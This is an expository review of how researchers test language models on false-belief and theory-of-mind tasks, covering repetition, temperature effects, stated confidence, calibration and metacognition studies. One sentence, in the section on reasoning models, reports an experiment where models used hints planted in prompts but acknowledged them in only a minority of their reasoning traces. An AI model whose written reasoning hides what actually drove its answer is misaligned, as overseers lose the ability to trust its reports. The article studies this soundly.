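# Confidence and consistency tests of language models' theory-of-mind answers

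## Belief questions, how models answer them, and two explanations of a right answer

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s, usually with false-belief tasks, in which a character in a short story believes something untrue and the child must say what that character thinks or will do. In the past few years researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models mostly do well. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, cite studies from 2023 and 2024 and judge that the best current models perform as well as humans across a range of these tests. They also judge this success brittle, because small changes to a story can make the models fail.

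A single right answer reveals little about how a model arrived at it. The classic stories and their correct answers are all over the internet, so they were very likely in the models' training text. Researchers therefore also repeat the question, ask the model how sure it is, reword the story, or add a second question whose answer has to fit the first. How much these checks can reveal is still disputed, because a model that works out what a character knows and a model that has only learned how such stories end may behave alike on several of them.

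### Sally, Anne and the marble

The best-known false-belief task dates from a 1985 experiment by Baron-Cohen and colleagues. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks:

- Where will Sally look for her marble? (the belief question: in the basket)
- Where is the marble really? (the reality question: in the box)
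- Where was the marble in the beginning? (the memory question: in the basket)

Young children tend to say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble is. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) that the reality and memory questions are controls, which confirm that a child who answers "basket" followed the story rather than guessed. A child who guesses between the two containers gets the belief question right half the time, but all three questions right only one time in eight.

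Children develop this ability with age. In an earlier version of the test, published by Wimmer and Perner in 1983, a boy called Maxi goes out to play and his mother moves the chocolate to another cupboard. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

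The mislabelled-container version uses a false label rather than a moved object. In an example that Keller and Eisenmann describe in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a character finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but holds popcorn, and cannot see inside it. The tester asks what the character thinks the bag contains, and the right answer is chocolate.

### Beliefs about beliefs

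Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A belief about what Sally believes is a second-order belief, as in "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket." Perner and Wimmer tested children's understanding of second-order beliefs in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. Mary and John see the van in the park, and the seller tells them he will stay there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The seller then changes his plans and tells John that he is going to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. The children were asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the right answer is the park. Children of six and seven could answer correctly, but many children can answer the first-order question at a younger age.

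The phrase "second-order" has two uses in this field, and *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) contains both. The paper asks GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo how a human observer would perceive a robot's behaviour, and calls this second-order theory of mind because the model has to infer what the human would think. It also uses the name "second-order tests" for its checks on the models' answers, including the conviction test, which repeats the same prompt. Unlike a second-order belief, which belongs to a character in a story, a second-order test is something a researcher does to a model's answer, so it works just as well on a first-order question. For example, asking a model ten times where Sally will look is a second-order test of a first-order belief.

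### From probabilities to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

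Suppose the prompt ends "Sally will look in the", and the model gives "basket" a probability of 80% and "box" 20%. About one run in five will then produce the wrong answer, "box", even though the model and the story are the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At half the standard temperature, the odds in favour of "basket" rise from four to one to sixteen to one. Consistent answers may therefore be due partly to the temperature setting as well as to the model.

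Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does this with 192 short passages that Trott and colleagues built from 12 templates in 2023. In each passage, an object moves from a start location to an end location, and a character either sees the move or misses it. The paper measures how much probability the model assigns to each location as the place where the character will search. Some passages end by mentioning a belief ("Dave thinks the book is in the...") and others mention only an action ("Dave looks for the book in the..."). The method also suits models that have learned only to continue text, which may assign a higher probability to the right location even if they cannot answer a question in the required format.

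Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model samples these steps token by token, just as it samples the answer. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce different steps and different answers, even if each answer was nearly certain given the steps before it. The written steps are also not a dependable record of how the model got its answer. Van Duijn and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

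### Inference and pattern matching

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it computes them in the same way. The phrase "has theory of mind" conflates the two. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table gives correct products without multiplying anything. They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching its own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

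Applied to belief questions, this gives two rival explanations of a right answer.

**Inference about beliefs** means that the model works out what the character saw or heard and derives the belief from that. Sally put the marble in the basket, was out of the room when Anne moved it, and hasn't been told since, so she still thinks it is in the basket. This is a weaker requirement than the one in Hu and colleagues' second question. The model's answer must depend on who knows what, but its procedure can be quite unlike the human one. The definition therefore doesn't depend on how humans infer beliefs, which psychologists disagree about. Some hold that people apply a folk theory of how minds work, and others that they imagine themselves in the other person's place.

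**Pattern matching** means that the model produces an answer by association with surface features of the text, without working out who knows what. For example, in stories where someone leaves, an object is moved, and the reader must say where the person will look, the answer is the first container. Verma and colleagues suspect something similar when they write that "approximate retrieval" passes for reasoning. Pattern matching doesn't require word-for-word recall, so newly written stories can rule out such recall and still leave the pattern in place. This is partly why Kosinski and Ullman could interpret such results in opposite ways.

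The stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues, in which Anne moves milk from the fridge to the pantry, make it easy to work out how well a model can do by following a pattern. They wrote three versions and asked four questions about each. In the second-order false-belief version, Sally comes back and sees where the milk is now, but Anne has left and does not know that Sally has seen it.

| Question | Sally watches the move | Sally is away | Sally finds out, unknown to Anne |
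|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

A rule that answers "pantry" to the reality question and "fridge" to every other question gets nine of the twelve cells right, including the whole middle column. That column is the classic false-belief story with its control questions and an added second-order question. The rule uses only the question and ignores who was in the room.

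Nematzadeh and colleagues trained small neural networks on these stories long before current models existed, so the scores are only of historical interest, but one error is still instructive. A memory network (an early design that stored the story's sentences and looked them up) often mastered the second-order question, which people find harder, while its median accuracy on "Where will Sally look?" was around one half in both false-belief versions. The researchers suspected that the network struggled to give different answers to the same question after two similar stories. When they changed the data so that both stories had the same answer, which was wrong for one of them, the median rose close to 100%. People who reason about Sally would have no such trouble with the correct answers and would find the altered ones baffling.

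### What each explanation predicts

Asking the same question again does the least to separate the two explanations. A model that infers Sally's belief from a clear story should give the same answer each time, but so should one that strongly associates the answer with a famous story. Unfamiliar stories might reveal a difference. Pattern matching predicts that answers will waver as stories become less like the well-known ones, even if the events are no harder to follow, whereas inference predicts trouble when there is more to keep track of.

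Rewording the story is more informative because some changes should alter the answer and others should not. If the marble becomes a coin and Sally gets a new name, her belief about where the object is stays the same, so a model that infers beliefs should give the same answer. If Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble, the answer should change to the box. If the model is matching patterns instead, its answer depends on how closely the story resembles familiar ones, so it may change in the first case or stay the same in the second. Van Duijn and colleagues note errors of the second kind, in which a model gives the false-belief answer to a story that looks like a false-belief task even though the character knows the truth.

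Several questions can depend on the same belief. If Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, she will look there and be surprised to find the basket empty. A model that infers its answers from that one belief should get them all right, or all wrong if it misjudged what Sally saw, so consistent wrong answers are compatible with inference. A model that matches patterns answers each question from a separate association. Its answers may well agree on a standard story, because the texts it learned from agree, but they should disagree where the combination is unusual.

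None of these predictions is strict. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. For example, a child who understands false beliefs can still fail a false-belief task because she misunderstood the question. Likewise, a model that infers beliefs may answer incorrectly because the question's format is unusual, so one wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the capacity.

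The two explanations can also both apply to the same model. Keller and Eisenmann argue against treating cognitive capacities as all or nothing, and a result from outside theory of mind shows what a mixture can look like. McCoy and colleagues, whose work van Duijn and colleagues summarise, found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely one. Familiarity with likely sentences evidently helped a great deal, but it cannot easily explain the 13%. Later reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. On belief questions, a model might infer the belief in some stories and fall back on a pattern in others, or it might infer a belief and then have a strong association override it. A test result may therefore be better evidence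 of which process dominates in a given kind of story than of which one the model has.

The checks that researchers use differ in what they set side by side:

| Check | What the tester does | What the check compares |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Puts the identical prompt in separate runs | The answers with one another |
| Stated confidence | Asks how sure the model is, in words or as a number | The reported confidence with whether the answer is right |
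| Persistence | Asks the model, in the same conversation, to reconsider | The answer before and after the request |
| Rewording | Changes the story or the question | The answers to the two versions, which should match only if the character's belief is the same in both |
| Linked questions | Asks several questions that depend on one belief | The answers with what that single belief implies |
| Prediction against inference | Asks what a character with a given belief will do, and what a character who acts in a given way believes | Success from belief to action with success from action to belief |

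## Agreement when the same question is asked again

Asking a model the same question again is the easiest of these checks to run. Verma and colleagues included it among the second-order tests they devised for robots. Their result shows how much repeat agreement, the share of runs that give the same answer, depends on a setting the tester chooses.

Verma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo could predict how a bystander would react to a robot's behavior. For example, Fetch, a robot that picks things up and carries them, has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. Its engineers know why, but a bystander may find this odd. If a language model could predict the bystander's reaction, the robot could check a plan with the model first and look for another if the predicted reaction was bad. The study used the versions of both models available in autumn 2023, which are long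 out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

### Twenty situations and a hundred people

Each prompt described a robot, its goals and its actions, and defined one of four kinds of behaviour:

- Explicable behaviour is what the observer would expect, given the robot's goal.
- Legible behaviour lets the observer tell which goal the robot is pursuing.
- Predictable behaviour lets the observer tell how the robot will go on, given the goal.
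- Obfuscatory behaviour keeps several goals open, so that the observer cannot tell the real one from the decoys.

The model then had to answer, usually with yes or no, whether a human observer would see the behaviour that way. The researchers wrote 20 situations, one for each kind of behaviour in each of five settings. In the Fetch legibility prompt, the robot has to take a block to one of two places, on its left or on its right. It picks up the block and takes a step left. The correct answer is that the observer would find this legible, and a follow-up multiple-choice question asked for the reason.

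Verma and colleagues put the same texts to 100 people whom they recruited online, 20 for each setting. These are the percentages who gave the answer that the researchers counted as right:

| Setting | Explicable | Legible | Predictable | Obfuscatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch carries a block | 30 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| A rover crosses a grid with blocked squares | 60 | 75 | 90 | 70 |
| The layout of a grid for a robot to move in | 55 | 85 | 90 | 55 |
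| A rescue robot carries medical kits | 35 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| A robot handles crates at a port | 40 | 65 | 80 | 90 |

The average is just over 70%, but for explicability it is only 44%. Six of the 20 people in the Fetch group agreed with the researchers that the tucking and crouching was inexplicable. I hesitate to call the other 14 wrong, because the model is meant to predict how a lay observer would see the robot, and they were lay observers.

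GPT-4 did well on the ordinary prompts when judged against the participants' answers. The researchers compared distributions of answers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was 0.04 between GPT-4 and the participants and 0.3 between GPT-4 and the answer key. It only compares overall distributions, so GPT-4 and the participants may still have made mistakes on different situations. The participants also tended to agree with GPT-4's written explanations, giving average ratings from 3.47 out of 5 for explicability to 4.23 for legibility.

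The questions differ in how much theory of mind they need. In the rover's explicability prompt, the observer doesn't know that some squares are blocked, so she expects the rover to take the direct route. The right answer depends on her ignorance, much as it does with Sally. The legibility prompt about grid layouts defines a legible layout as one that leaves the robot the fewest possible plans, so a model can answer by counting plans.

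### Two changes to the prompt

Verma and colleagues thought the good scores created an illusion of theory of mind, and they wrote two variants of the prompts to test this. (The two example prompts in the body of the paper carry each other's titles; the appendix has them the right way round.)

The Uninformative Context variant gives the robot a label such as "Not a Legible Agent". The observer looks at the label but cannot read, so it can't affect her view of the robot and the answer should stay the same. In the Fetch prompts, the label always contradicts the right answer, so a model that reacts to the words and overlooks that she can't read them will tend to get it wrong. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of behaviour.

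The Inconsistent Belief variant inserts one sentence in the middle of the prompt: "The human observer can not see the robot acting in the environment." It also permits the answer "Can't say", which is now correct. GPT-4 chose it in one of 20 cases.

That dramatic score is hard to interpret. Verma and colleagues present both variants as changes that should not affect the response, but this one always changes the right answer to "Can't say". A program that picks "Can't say" whenever the option appears would score 20 out of 20 without representing anyone's beliefs. Some of the prompts are also muddled. In the rescue prompts, the observer has a view of the scene from above but then cannot see the robot. One of the grid-layout prompts asks whether a single layout was designed for obfuscation, but offers "Setup A", "Setup B" and "Can't say" as answers.

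But muddled prompts can't explain all 19 errors, because the four Fetch prompts have neither fault and GPT-4 got at most one of them right. A more general explanation is that the question asks "would you find such a plan legible?" right after describing the plan, so GPT-4 may have taken it as a hypothetical question about an observer who does see the plan. The score also fits the researchers' belief that GPT-4 simply ignored the inserted sentence.

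To test how these changes affect people, Verma and colleagues showed 20 new participants a video of the real robot picking up a block and stepping left. Eighteen of them correctly called this legible. When the robot wore a label in print too small to read, 17 called it legible. When the researchers blurred the robot out, 15 chose "Can't say" and five chose "No". Verma and colleagues conclude that the changes did not affect people.

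This covers only one of the 20 situations, and the blurred video was an easier task than GPT-4's. The participants only had to report that they could not see the robot. GPT-4 had the plan in its prompt and had to set it aside to answer for someone who had not seen it. The results also count against a strict standard that the researchers mention, under which a single wrong answer after an irrelevant change is enough to reject a model's apparent ability. Three of the 20 people failed with the unreadable label, and nobody would conclude from this that they have no theory of mind.

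### The conviction test

In the third test, Verma and colleagues sent each prompt to the model ten independent times without changing it and checked whether the yes-or-no answers matched, regardless of whether they were right. They expected a system with theory of mind to give the same answer all ten times. GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave answers that had nothing to do with the question. Verma and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 prompts got mixed answers from GPT-4, or whether those answers split closer to nine to one or five to five.

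The name "conviction test" is misleading because the test measures only how often GPT-4 repeats an answer when asked the same question again. It doesn't involve asking GPT-4 how confident it is or challenging an answer to see whether it changes. A model's answers could all express certainty and still be "yes" in seven runs and "no" in three.

The main results, including the switching between answers from which the paper draws its conclusion about conviction, come from runs at temperature 2, the highest setting available. Verma and colleagues repeated the test at temperatures 0 and 1, but they report these results only as charts in the appendix, without discussion. The text gives figures for these two settings only where it compares GPT-4 with the participants and the answer key. From temperature 0 to temperature 1, GPT-4's distance from the participants rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.07, and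 its distance from the answer key rose from 0.3 to 0.35. GPT-4's overall results therefore seem to have changed little between the two settings, although changes in individual answers may have cancelled out.

### What temperature does to ten answers

A model's token probabilities come from scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. Write z(i) for the score of token i and T for the temperature. The probability of drawing token i is then

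p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. If only "yes" and "no" are in play, this simplifies to

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L/T))

where L is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". This is also the log-odds of "yes" at temperature 1, that is, the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose L is 4. At temperature 1, the odds in favour of "yes" are about 55 to one, so a single draw gives "yes" 98.2% of the time. Temperature 2 halves the log-odds, which reduces the odds to their square root, about 7.4 to one, and a single draw gives "yes" 88.1% of the time. Raising these percentages to the tenth power gives the chance that ten draws are all "yes", which is about 83% at temperature 1 and 28% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so all ten agree.

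The same calculation for other log-odds gives:

| Log-odds for "yes" | One draw is "yes" at temperature 1 | Ten draws agree at 0 | Ten draws agree at 1 | Ten draws agree at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 83% | 28% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 100% | 99.7% | 83% |

The tester's choice of temperature can therefore decide the outcome of the conviction test. If GPT-4 had log-odds of 4 on all 20 prompts, its ten answers would not all match on about 14 prompts at temperature 2, about three at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0, even though the model was the same. To have a 95% chance of giving ten matching answers to a single prompt at temperature 2, a model needs odds of about 38,000 to one at temperature 1, which theory of mind does not obviously require.

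The switching shows that, on at least some prompts, GPT-4 did not overwhelmingly prefer one answer over the other. But the model's token probabilities would show this more precisely, without repeated runs.

High temperature could also explain GPT-3.5-turbo's irrelevant answers. The two-answer formula leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which can matter a lot at temperature 2. Suppose there are 100,000 other tokens and each scores 16 below "yes". Their combined chance is about 1% at temperature 1 but about 97% at temperature 2, where the output is mostly noise. Real scores are less uniform, but the example shows why a model can produce nonsense at temperature 2 on a question it answers sensibly at temperature 1.

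Agreement at temperature 0 reveals almost nothing about how confident the model is. In theory, a model with log-odds of 0.2, which is close to a coin toss, still gives the same answer ten times out of ten. In practice, the answers may differ. *Evaluating GPT-4 Theory of Mind Capabilities*, an online write-up of tests on ToMi, describes GPT-4 giving varying output to the same prompt at temperature 0. ToMi is a 2019 set of stories with questions about what the characters know and believe. Rounding is one possible cause of the variation. Small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers can change the last digits of the scores, and this can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Even a tester who chooses temperature 0 to get a repeatable result should therefore run the prompt more than once.

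Ten runs is also a small sample. A model that answers "yes" 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering "yes" ten times in a row, so ten matching answers can't rule out that the model would give the other answer a quarter of the time.

For reasoning models, the calculation also has to account for variation in the intermediate steps. Suppose nine in ten of a model's reasoning traces conclude that Sally will look in the basket, one in ten conclude that she will look in the box, and the final answer always follows the trace. All ten runs would then agree about 35% of the time. The final token's probability doesn't reveal this disagreement, so testers have to repeat the whole run to find it. This makes repetition more useful here than it was for GPT-4's one-word answers. Testers can still repeat runs when a developer fixes the temperature, but they can't find out how the result would change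 at another setting.

Verma and colleagues point out that a robot that gets a different answer each time will behave unreliably, so its designer has a practical reason to care about repeat agreement. But a designer is unlikely to run the model at temperature 2, and could also ask several times and take the majority answer. If a model gives its preferred answer 88% of the time, the majority of nine runs will be that answer 99.8% of the time. Repeat agreement doesn't measure whether the preferred answer is right. If the log-odds are 4 in favour of the wrong answer, every figure in the table stays the same, but the answer the model consistently prefers is wrong. Even the simple rule for the milk stories, which ignores who was in the room, has perfect repeat agreement.

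The conviction test has no human comparison either. Each participant answered each question once, so the study doesn't show how often a person would repeat the same answer if asked ten times, and people do sometimes change their answers on a retest. The percentages in the first table measure agreement between people, not each person's consistency. For example, the Fetch group split 14 to 6 on explicability, but each of those 20 people might have given the same answer every time.

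### How much current models vary

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 258 psychology experiments on commonsense reasoning, with topics including theory of mind, causal reasoning, moral judgement and intuitive physics. The researchers gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, normally running each question ten times. They also measured how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly at temperature 1, and compared this with how much people's answers vary. These figures cover the experiments generally, not belief questions specifically.

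At the same temperature, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 38%, Gemma 4 showed 14% and Claude Opus showed 10%. GPT-5.2's answers therefore varied about seven times as much as Claude Opus's.

The human variability in these percentages is the spread across different people, while the model variability is the spread across runs of one model, so the percentages don't show whether models are more or less consistent than people. Many of the experiments also ask for a rating on a scale, such as how much blame someone deserves, and have no right answer. Moving between 60 and 70 on such a scale is a different kind of variation from GPT-4's switching between yes and no.

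The models with the least variable answers also weren't consistently the ones whose average answers best matched people's. On the text experiments, the match (measured by R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.51 for GPT-5.2 and 0.45 for Gemma 4 26B. Claude Opus and Gemma 4 had the least variable answers, but Claude Opus had the second-best match and Gemma 4 the worst. Four models are too few to establish or rule out a relationship.

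In one theory-of-mind experiment, participants see a picture of the route some pirates took from their landing place to the spot where they dug for treasure. The pirates passed close to a map and didn't pick it up, which suggests that they already knew where the treasure was. Asked to rate this from 0 to 100, 40 people gave an average of 82, while Claude Opus averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs split into two groups, one answering between 80 and 85, close to the human average, and the other between 20 and 30, closer to the other two models' averages.

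In the runs with high ratings, Gemini read the picture correctly and drew the same inference as the participants. If the low ratings came from misreading the picture, as GPT-5.2's did in the explanation Wu and colleagues quote, then the disagreement between runs is weak evidence about Gemini's ability to infer beliefs. Averaging the runs would be misleading, because it could produce a rating around 50 that Gemini never gave. The researchers picked this example because the models did badly on it, so it is not typical. Still, a tester who only counted matching answers would not see that some runs drew the participants' inference, or that the others may have misread the picture.

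The same set of hard cases includes a question about vision rather than theory of mind that two models got wrong in every run. It shows an object under a cloth and asks which of two uncovered objects it is. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus did so in nine. Gemini and GPT-5.2 would therefore pass a conviction test on this question with the wrong answer.

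Low average variability doesn't guarantee steady answers to a particular question. In an experiment on how people interpret prices, Fred says his new laptop cost $51, and the model rates how likely each of ten possible prices is. Claude Opus, the steadiest of the four models overall, put 90–95% on the literal price in five runs and gave every price the same rating in the other five.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models how people's answers would be distributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distribution was much closer to the human distribution than its ten repeated answers were. On the text experiments, the median distance from the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for the stated distribution and 0.29 for the repeated answers. Gemini can therefore describe a range of opinion that its repeated answers don't show. Wu and colleagues treat the two as separate quantities because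 the stated distribution is a prediction about other people, while the spread of repeated answers is variation in the model's own output.

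## Stated confidence and whether it tracks being right

The most direct way to find out how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it. A limited search found no study that does this with false-belief tasks or other standard theory-of-mind questions. The closest is ObjexMT, a benchmark that Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own thinking. In ObjexMT, the model reads a conversation, infers the conversation's hidden objective and reports its confidence in that inference. This is closer to working out what somebody wants than what they falsely believe.

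The experiments that do collect confidence use other kinds of questions, mostly about general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. They show how a confidence report can mislead a tester, but their numbers may not hold for false-belief stories such as the Sally-Anne test.

### Three readings of confidence

Suppose a tester asks where Sally will look, and a model answers "basket". The tester can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, look up the token probability of "basket", or write "please think again carefully" to see whether the model keeps its answer.

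A model's token probability, stated confidence and persistence are produced in different ways, so they may not agree, even though a person who is sure of something will usually say so and stick to it. The token probability exists before the model writes anything about how sure it is. Stated confidence is more sampled text, so the model might write "95%" mainly because high numbers tend to follow answers in its training text. Persistence depends on a second answer to a longer prompt that includes a request to reconsider.

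Token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of confidence. A model may split its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "basket", "her basket" and "the basket". In a reasoning model, the final token's probability doesn't reflect any disagreement between runs. Some developers don't give testers full access to the probabilities.

### Calibration, overconfidence and sensitivity

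A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence on a set of questions Q as

overconfidence(Q) = conf(Q) − acc(Q)

where conf is the average confidence and acc is the share of right answers. A negative value means underconfidence.

Here is an invented example, in which a model answers ten belief questions and gets eight right:

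| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 |

Its accuracy is 80% and its average confidence is 91.5%, so it is overconfident by 11.5 percentage points.

Calibration doesn't show whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This is called confidence sensitivity, and the usual measure is the type-2 AUROC. ("Type 1" refers to the task of answering the question, and "type 2" to the task of judging the answer.) The score is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate them.

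The example has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of right and wrong answers. No right answer has higher confidence than the wrong answer at 95%, but four tie with it, which gives 2 points. Four right answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 90% and three tie with it, which gives 5.5 points. The AUROC is therefore 7.5/16, or 0.47, so the model's confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The least confident answer is right, so a tester who double-checked only that answer would find no errors.

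A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If the model here had stated 80% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated over the ten questions, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. If it had stated 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one, its AUROC would have been 1, but it would have been underconfident by 22 points. Poor sensitivity is the more serious fault for a tester. She can correct steady overconfidence by subtracting 11.5 points from every number, but she can't fix poor sensitivity this way because the subtraction doesn't change the order of the answers.

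Two errors are far too few for a reliable AUROC. If the model had stated 80% confidence instead of 95% for one of its wrong answers, the AUROC would have risen from 0.47 to 0.81. Sensitivity also depends on how good the model is at the task. Liu and colleagues describe a way to account for this by dividing meta-d′, a measure of sensitivity, by d′, the corresponding measure of task performance. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information behind the answer.

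### What models report and what their probabilities contain

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare stated confidence with token probability in *CogBattery*, which gives 54 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) text versions of 13 psychology experiments. One experiment consists of two-choice general-knowledge questions in French, each followed by a confidence rating. The human figures come from 181 people in an earlier study.

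| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 72% |
| Average stated confidence | 86% | 79% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 7 points |
| Type-2 AUROC of stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The models were less accurate than people on average, yet more confident. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, in 47 of the 54 models and on average in every model family.

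Token probabilities tracked correctness much better than stated confidence did. Hou and colleagues reran 51 of the models and recorded the probabilities of the two options. In the 41 models with enough usable probabilities, the AUROC was 0.76, against 0.57 for the same models' stated confidence on the same questions. They chose the cut-off for "enough" after seeing the data, but the AUROC for all 48 models that allowed the calculation was still 0.71, the same as for people. The probabilities therefore contain a good deal of information about which answers are right, and most of it is missing from the stated confidence. Within a typical model, the two measures correlated at only 0.16.

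The gap may be smaller in large models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.03 below people's, with an uncertainty interval from 0.14 below to 0.10 above. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

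CogBattery doesn't include closed models such as GPT or Claude, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a model can expect its best score by stating its true probability of being right. The ten invented answers above score 0.18, and a model that stated 80% every time would have scored 0.16. The most accurate frontier model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. Some of the questions were deliberately unknowable, which especially penalizes models that always state high confidence.

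Whether models are overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* includes estimation questions in which an answer counts as correct if it falls within a set number of years of the truth. With a margin of 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. As the margin narrowed, their stated confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, so they became more overconfident. A model might therefore be underconfident on the standard Sally story, which is easy for current models, and overconfident on a complicated second-order one. In the same paper, stated confidence tracked accuracy better in reasoning models than in other models.

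Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability that their 52-billion-parameter model assigned to "true" was quite well calibrated. After further training based on people's ratings of its answers, calibration appeared to be very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 98% to 83% but keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it improves calibration without changing the AUROC.

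The chat format also affects confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers, either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. They report up to 26% higher confidence when the answer appeared as the model's own. Since the answers were the same, this increase is unrelated to accuracy.

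Asking for a bet instead of a number may not avoid these problems. In another CogBattery experiment, models judged whether strings of letters followed the rules of an artificial grammar, then wagered one or two imaginary sweets on each judgement. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same wager. If a right answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, always betting high makes sense for a model that is right more than half the time, so a constant high bet doesn't prove poor self-knowledge. But 29 of the 37 always bet low, including Gemma 3 27B, which judged 87% of the strings correctly.

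The cause seems to be that many models choose a wager by its label rather than its amount. Hou and colleagues relabelled the wagers A and B and swapped which letter stood for the larger one. Thirty of the 51 models they reran chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Anyone who uses bets to measure confidence therefore has to vary the labels.

CogBattery also contains false-belief stories. The models answered 77% of the belief questions correctly, and people answered 98% correctly. Hou and colleagues didn't collect confidence for these stories, so the results don't show whether the models were less sure of the ones they got wrong.

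### Knowledge of the question or knowledge of oneself

Even a high AUROC would leave it unclear whether the model's confidence reflects knowledge of itself or knowledge of which questions are hard. A student who predicts that she will get a hard-looking exam question wrong may well be right, but the prediction would be just as good for anyone else in the class, so it draws more on her knowledge of exam questions than on her knowledge of herself.

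In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for individuated metacognition. They use the term for a model's ability to judge what it in particular can do, without trying the task, beyond any signal that all models share. They used six benchmarks of factual, legal, mathematical and programming questions. In their main test, before a model attempted a question, they asked it to say, yes or no, whether it could answer.

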